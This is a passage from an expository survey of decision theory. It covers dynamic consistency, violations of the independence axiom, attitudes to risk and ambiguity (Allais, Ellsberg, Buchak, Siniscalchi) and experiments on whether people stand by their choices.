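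The theorem applies only to people whose behaviour meets these conditions in every finite decision tree. Hammond (2022) retains this requirement in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. Someone who meets the conditions only in the trees they actually face need not satisfy independence. Critics have mostly attacked the conditions rather than the requirement that they hold in every tree. Fishburn and Wakker note that these critics split independence into a few dynamic principles and give up whichever seems least tenable.

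### Past risks, plans and foresight

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism. A person who has drawn the white ball has already borne a 75% risk of getting nothing, and Machina thinks that risk can still matter to them. They should keep comparing the two options as parts of the whole lottery, as they did before the draw. They then take the gamble as planned, so they have no reason to pay the trader's second fee.

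In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If only the remaining possibilities mattered, she would have to agree, and then agree again after the next toss. She can sensibly answer that Benjamin has had his chance.

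The example is convincing because a past chance is relevant to fairness, but it is less clear why it should be relevant to someone choosing between sums of money. Two people with the same wealth and tastes may now face the same choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. On Machina's view, they may rationally choose differently because one of them could have lost at an earlier stage. The view also does not specify how far back to look, which matters because everyone has survived a great many risks.

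Edward McClennen replied in a 1990 book that a rational person can keep to a plan, an approach he called resolute choice. A resolute person would take the sure 3,000 if they faced the choice without a prior plan, but takes the gamble because they decided on it beforehand. Resolute choice also gives up consequentialism, but for a different reason from Machina's. Suppose someone learns about the earlier draw only after the white ball has appeared. They have borne the risk but never made a plan, so Machina's reason for gambling applies to them but McClennen's does not.

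Resolute people do better by their own initial standards, because they get the lottery they wanted without paying anyone to hold them to it. But it is hard to say why they should act on a past judgement if, apart from the plan, they would now prefer the sure sum. People do keep resolutions and promises in this way, so the idea is not absurd, but not everyone can do it at will.

Those who can't may still protect themselves with foresight. What economists call a sophisticated chooser predicts what they will want later and picks the best plan they would actually carry out. They give up dynamic consistency. When the trader offers the first swap, this person sees that they would later pay to reverse it, and would end up with 2,400 or a loss of 100. Before the draw, they value this prospect at about 627 and the original ticket at 872, so they refuse.

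A person with foresight therefore defeats this trader, but may still pay for something they could have had for free. Suppose that in the original two-stage problem someone offers, for 100, to bind them to the gamble. The gamble is worth 943 to them after this payment. If they refuse the offer, they will later take the sure sum, which leaves them with a prospect worth 872, so they pay. Yet they could have taken the gamble without paying, which would have left them 100 better off whatever the outcome. They can answer that this free plan was not really open to them because they would not have carried it out. Much of the dispute is about whether this answer is a good excuse or an admission of irrationality.

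People can also give up reduction. In Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game, most people chose the sure 3,000 before the first stage, so they did not make the plan that the argument attributes to them. People who choose the sure sum both before and after the draw are dynamically consistent and cannot be exploited in this way, though they still violate independence when they compare the single-stage lotteries.

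### Refusing free information

A person who satisfies independence never loses expected utility by receiving free information, since they can always ignore it. Conversely, Wakker (1988) proved in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that, given the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, anyone who violates independence will in some situation prefer not to receive free information.

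Suppose that in the two-stage problem you can choose between the two options either before you know the colour of the ball or after someone has told you, at no charge. If you choose before, you take the gamble and have a 20% chance of 4,000. If you choose after learning that the ball is white, you take the sure sum, so overall you have a 25% chance of 3,000. You prefer the 20% chance of 4,000, so if you can foresee your choice you will ask not to be told. The same happens with any violation of independence. Someone who prefers P to Q, but prefers a mixture of Q with R to the same mixture of P with R, would rather not know whether R has been ruled out before they choose.

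People may refuse information for ordinary reasons, such as fear of bad news, a wish to avoid responsibility or the effort of taking it in. Wakker sets these aside by assuming that the information changes only the probabilities, and holds that a theorist should describe such reasons as part of the outcomes. A referee objected that the argument tacitly assumes dynamic consistency, which is more or less equivalent to independence. Wakker replies that the person only has to choose what they prefer when the time comes and foresee that they will. They need not approve of that choice in advance.

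Wakker concedes that the defence may look circular, because he attributes any reasonable refusal of free information to something outside the model. He offers the result partly as a proposal for how decision theory should define its terms, and hopes readers will want a normative theory in which free information is always welcome.

The result is no objection to Machina's or McClennen's chooser, who takes the gamble after hearing about the white ball and so loses nothing by hearing. The foresighted chooser has no use for the information in this example, because it reveals only whether the choice will matter, and no plan that depends on it improves on the plan to gamble. They stay ignorant to avoid a later choice that they now disapprove of. Refusing information looks worse when it could also guide the choice, as a medical test does, because the person may then give up something useful to keep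 control of their future behaviour.

### Buchak's defence of caring about risk

The replies so far show how someone can violate independence without being exploited, but not why a rational person would want to. The philosopher Lara Buchak tried to explain this in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*.

Buchak starts from the idea that rational people take good means to their ends. To do so, they need to know the utility of each outcome, or how much they value it, and its probability. She argues that they must also decide how far a chance of something better makes up for a risk of something worse. Expected utility theory allows only one answer, since it requires an improvement with probability ½ to count exactly half as much as a certain one. Buchak thinks rational people can differ on this, as they can about ends. Because only one of the outcomes will happen, she sees no reason why everyone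 must go by the average. Some people care more about how bad the worst case is, and others care more about how good the best case is.

Her formula is the rank-dependent one, applied to a person's own probabilities, with a risk function r as the weighting function. Suppose a concert and a dinner on different days would each add 10 to your utility, whether or not you have the other. You will get the concert if a coin lands heads, and you can choose whether to get the dinner on heads or on tails. Both arrangements have an expected utility of 10. With r(p) = p², having both on heads is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5, while having one on each side is worth 10, because you are certain to get one of them. Preferring the second arrangement seems reasonable, and diminishing enjoyment does not explain it, because neither event changes the utility of the other.

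The same concern explains Allais's choices. The worst outcome of A, a sure $1 million, is far better than the worst outcome of B, whereas C and D have the same worst outcome, getting nothing. Because the attraction of certainty belongs to the gamble as a whole, Buchak's explanation, unlike the reply about regret, does not require that getting nothing feel worse after B than after D.

One objection to Buchak's theory is that it has all the same problems with sequences of choices. Buchak accepts that a risk-averse person may rationally refuse free evidence, and thinks they can handle sequences by planning ahead. This is unlikely to satisfy critics who think dynamic consistency is part of taking good means to one's ends, since a person who pays to bind themselves has done worse than they could have.

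Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a different objection in 2017. If the gamble as a whole matters, we have to decide which risks are part of it. Someone who wins $1 million still faces a lifetime of other risks, so A is not really a sure thing. If we include those risks, the theory may no longer recommend the choices that made it attractive.

When gambles are evaluated over a whole life, an unrelated risk can nearly eliminate the range of utilities for which someone makes both of Allais's choices. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of k, with r(p) = p². A is better than B if k is below 2.99, and D is better than C if k is above 1.21, so anyone with k between these values makes both choices. Now suppose that a separate coin toss later in life will add 10 to utility if it lands heads. Over the whole life, A is worth 3.5 and B is worth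 3.43 + 0.055k, so A is better only if k is below about 1.27. C is worth 2.561 and D is worth 2.5 + 0.055k, so D is better if k is above 1.11.

Buchak could reply that people may consider one decision at a time. But then their choices depend on what they count as a single decision, and Buchak would have to justify counting one way rather than another. This problem does not arise in expected utility theory as long as the contributions of separate parts of life to utility simply add up, because an independent risk then adds the same amount to the value of every option.

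### Changing one's mind about an ambiguous urn

The conflict between plans and later choices also arises when the probabilities are unknown. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, 30 balls are red and 60 are black or yellow. Suppose a ball is drawn and you will learn whether it is yellow. If it is not, you can choose a bet that pays $10 on red or one that pays $10 on black. A yellow ball pays you nothing in one version and $10 in the other.

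In the first version, you choose between a plan that pays on red and one that pays on black. In the second, one plan pays on red or yellow and the other on black or yellow. If you make Ellsberg's choices, you plan to bet on red in the first version and on black in the second. But once you know that the ball is not yellow, the two versions offer the same bets with the same information. If your choice depends only on what can still happen, it will be the same in both versions, so you will depart from your plan in one of them. If you keep to both plans, your choice depends on what a yellow ball would have paid, although you know that the ball is not yellow.

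No clever way of updating a capacity can avoid this. One common rule updates every prior in the core and takes the lowest result. For a convex capacity v and an event A that is part of the event E that you learn, it gives

v(A | E) = v(A) / [v(A) + 1 − v(A or not E)].

With the capacity used earlier for this urn, red has a capacity of 1/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/2. After you learn that the ball is not yellow, red's capacity becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4 and black's becomes (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3. You now prefer red in both versions, which reverses your plan in the second. An updating rule that favoured black would reverse your plan in the first.

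In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008; journal version 2009) use this conflict to argue that Ellsberg's choices are not rational. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing it analyzed. Their analysis starts with a person who sticks to plans and values each bet by its worst case over all possible urns.

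Before the draw, this person can pay $3 so that a yellow ball pays $10 instead of nothing. If they pay and plan to bet on black, their worst-case expected payoff is $6.67 minus the fee, or $3.67. If they don't pay, the best plan is to bet on red, which is worth $3.33. So they pay, and when they learn that the ball is not yellow, they bet on black. If the price had been $4, they would not have paid, and with the same information they would have bet on red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the sunk-cost error of letting money already spent affect a later decision.

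They also criticise the other responses. Someone who doesn't foresee their change of mind can, like the trader, end up with less money whatever the colour of the ball. Someone who does may refuse to learn whether the ball is yellow, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose not to look at available data ought to be embarrassed.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that people discard any priors that would lead them to abandon their plan. In the example with the fee, someone who has paid would rule out every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, while someone who has not paid would keep them all, although both have learned the same thing. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict their theory to information that causes no reversals, such as whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also apply to people who learn something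 else.

One explanation of Ellsberg's choices is that people apply a useful habit, caution about bets, in the wrong place. In ordinary life, a person who offers you a bet often knows more than you do or can influence the odds, so caution makes sense. People remain cautious in the laboratory even though nobody is manipulating the urn.

### Siniscalchi's reply

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, accepts the examples but denies that they reveal irrationality. A theorist can combine any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in representing attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three. Wanting both consequentialism and dynamic consistency is reasonable, but Siniscalchi regards this as a preference about theories that no basic principle of rationality requires.

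Siniscalchi also thinks that "information aversion" is the wrong name for what the foresighted person does. Choosing to learn the colour first gives you more information, but it also leaves the decision to your later self. To isolate the value of information, we have to let people commit to a plan whether or not they will learn the colour. Information then never hurts anyone whose preferences are complete and transitive, because they can commit to a plan that ignores it.

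In one of Siniscalchi's examples, adapted so that red is the colour whose proportion is known, you must choose without information between a bet that pays $10 on red or yellow and one that pays $10 on black alone. The better bet has a worst-case expected value of $3.33. If you can first learn whether the ball is yellow and commit yourself to a plan, you can bet on yellow if it is and on black if it is not, which raises the worst-case expected value to $6.67. Without commitment, you will switch to red when you learn that the ball is not yellow. You are then back to a bet on red or yellow, worth $3.33, so the information adds nothing. In a richer example, the information keeps part of its value even without commitment.

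People sometimes commit themselves in advance to resist temptation, as when a smoker throws away the cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison with ambiguity. They argue that a smoker cannot reason the craving away, whereas an attitude to ambiguity is part of how a person thinks about the world and can be revised. Siniscalchi replies that a theorist should let people revise their preferences first and then study those that remain. If someone has thought it over and still prefers black beforehand and red afterwards, calling the second preference a mistake only repeats the demand for dynamic consistency.

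This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't justify the preferences, and it relies on some people keeping them after reflection. Siniscalchi is also uneasy about the alternative of giving up consequentialism. Suppose the urn has 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and a person who follows Hanany and Klibanoff's rule learns that the ball is not yellow. If yellow would have paid $1, the rule can leave the person with a single prior, and so with no ambiguity. If yellow would have paid nothing, the person keeps the full set of priors. Ambiguity is supposed to come from a lack of information, yet here it depends on a payment that can no longer happen. Siniscalchi therefore favours foresight, which Siniscalchi (2011) develops into a general theory.

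Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing theories had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but holds that a rational person in an ambiguous situation should look for robust options. Such choices depend on which other options are available, so they can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Hill (2020) argues that theorists have stated dynamic consistency wrongly, because a plan covers the contingencies that a person expects to face, and someone who receives unexpected information has not broken any plan for it. On this view, dynamic consistency does not conflict with sensitivity to ambiguity. But the view offers little help to someone who knows in advance that they will learn whether the ball is yellow and may not want to.

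### Whether people stand by their choices

Al-Najjar and Weinstein agree with Siniscalchi that rational choices are those people keep on reflection. Savage made Allais's choices when he first saw the problem. He wrote in his 1954 book that he then restated the lotteries as numbered tickets, saw that the options differed on only a few tickets, and concluded that his choice of D had been an error. He did not revise his choices in Ellsberg's problem.

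In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students choice problems like Allais's and Ellsberg's, had them read an argument against their choices, and then let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the sure-thing principle continued to do so. The samples were small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people violate the principle only because nobody has explained it to them.

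Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for the axioms in 2022. They first asked people, with money at stake, to select the general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and independence was one of the options. Most people selected the standard axioms, and far fewer selected rules that contradicted them. They then chose between lotteries, and whenever their choices broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. Many changed their choices to fit the rule.

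To follow independence, Slovic and Tversky's students had to give up a choice they had already made, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had first endorsed a rule in the abstract, where independence sounds most plausible. Endorsing a rule may also create some pressure to obey it. Neither procedure is obviously neutral, and a person could honestly give different answers in the two.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods that don't involve asking people about axioms. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew the chooser's aims and could calculate perfectly would choose differently. In their main experiment, 999 online participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30, or between the same two options with the probabilities divided by five. People took the safer option 15 percentage points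 more often when the probabilities weren't divided, which is the common ratio effect.

One method is to check whether people understand the options. Participants filled in tables with the probability and payment for each kind of ticket. The effect was 15 points when the tables were correct and 8 points when they contained an error, so misunderstanding does not seem to produce it. Another method is to treat low confidence as a sign of a poor choice. The effect reversed to −15 points among choices that people rated below 50 out of 100 for confidence, and was 19 points among the rest. By this standard, the people who do not show the effect are the ones making improvable choices.

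The remaining method looks for the same pattern in tasks without risk. Every ticket in an option pays the same amount, so one option simply pays more than the other, but participants have to work out the amounts. Their mistakes still produced a pattern like the common ratio effect, of 14 points compared with 17 for the real lotteries in the same group, so by this standard the effect is itself an error.

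Bernheim and colleagues find faults in all three methods. The comprehension check missed about a quarter of the plain mistakes in the riskless tasks, where anyone who had filled in the table correctly only had to pick the larger of two payments. Many people reported low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly, or because they found the two options almost equally good, rather than because they doubted their decision. Some participants thought the riskless tasks involved risk too, which weakened the comparison with those tasks. When Bernheim and colleagues made the absence of risk clearer, or looked only at tasks that participants had understood, the common ratio effect stayed strong for the real lotteries and became much weaker for the riskless tasks.
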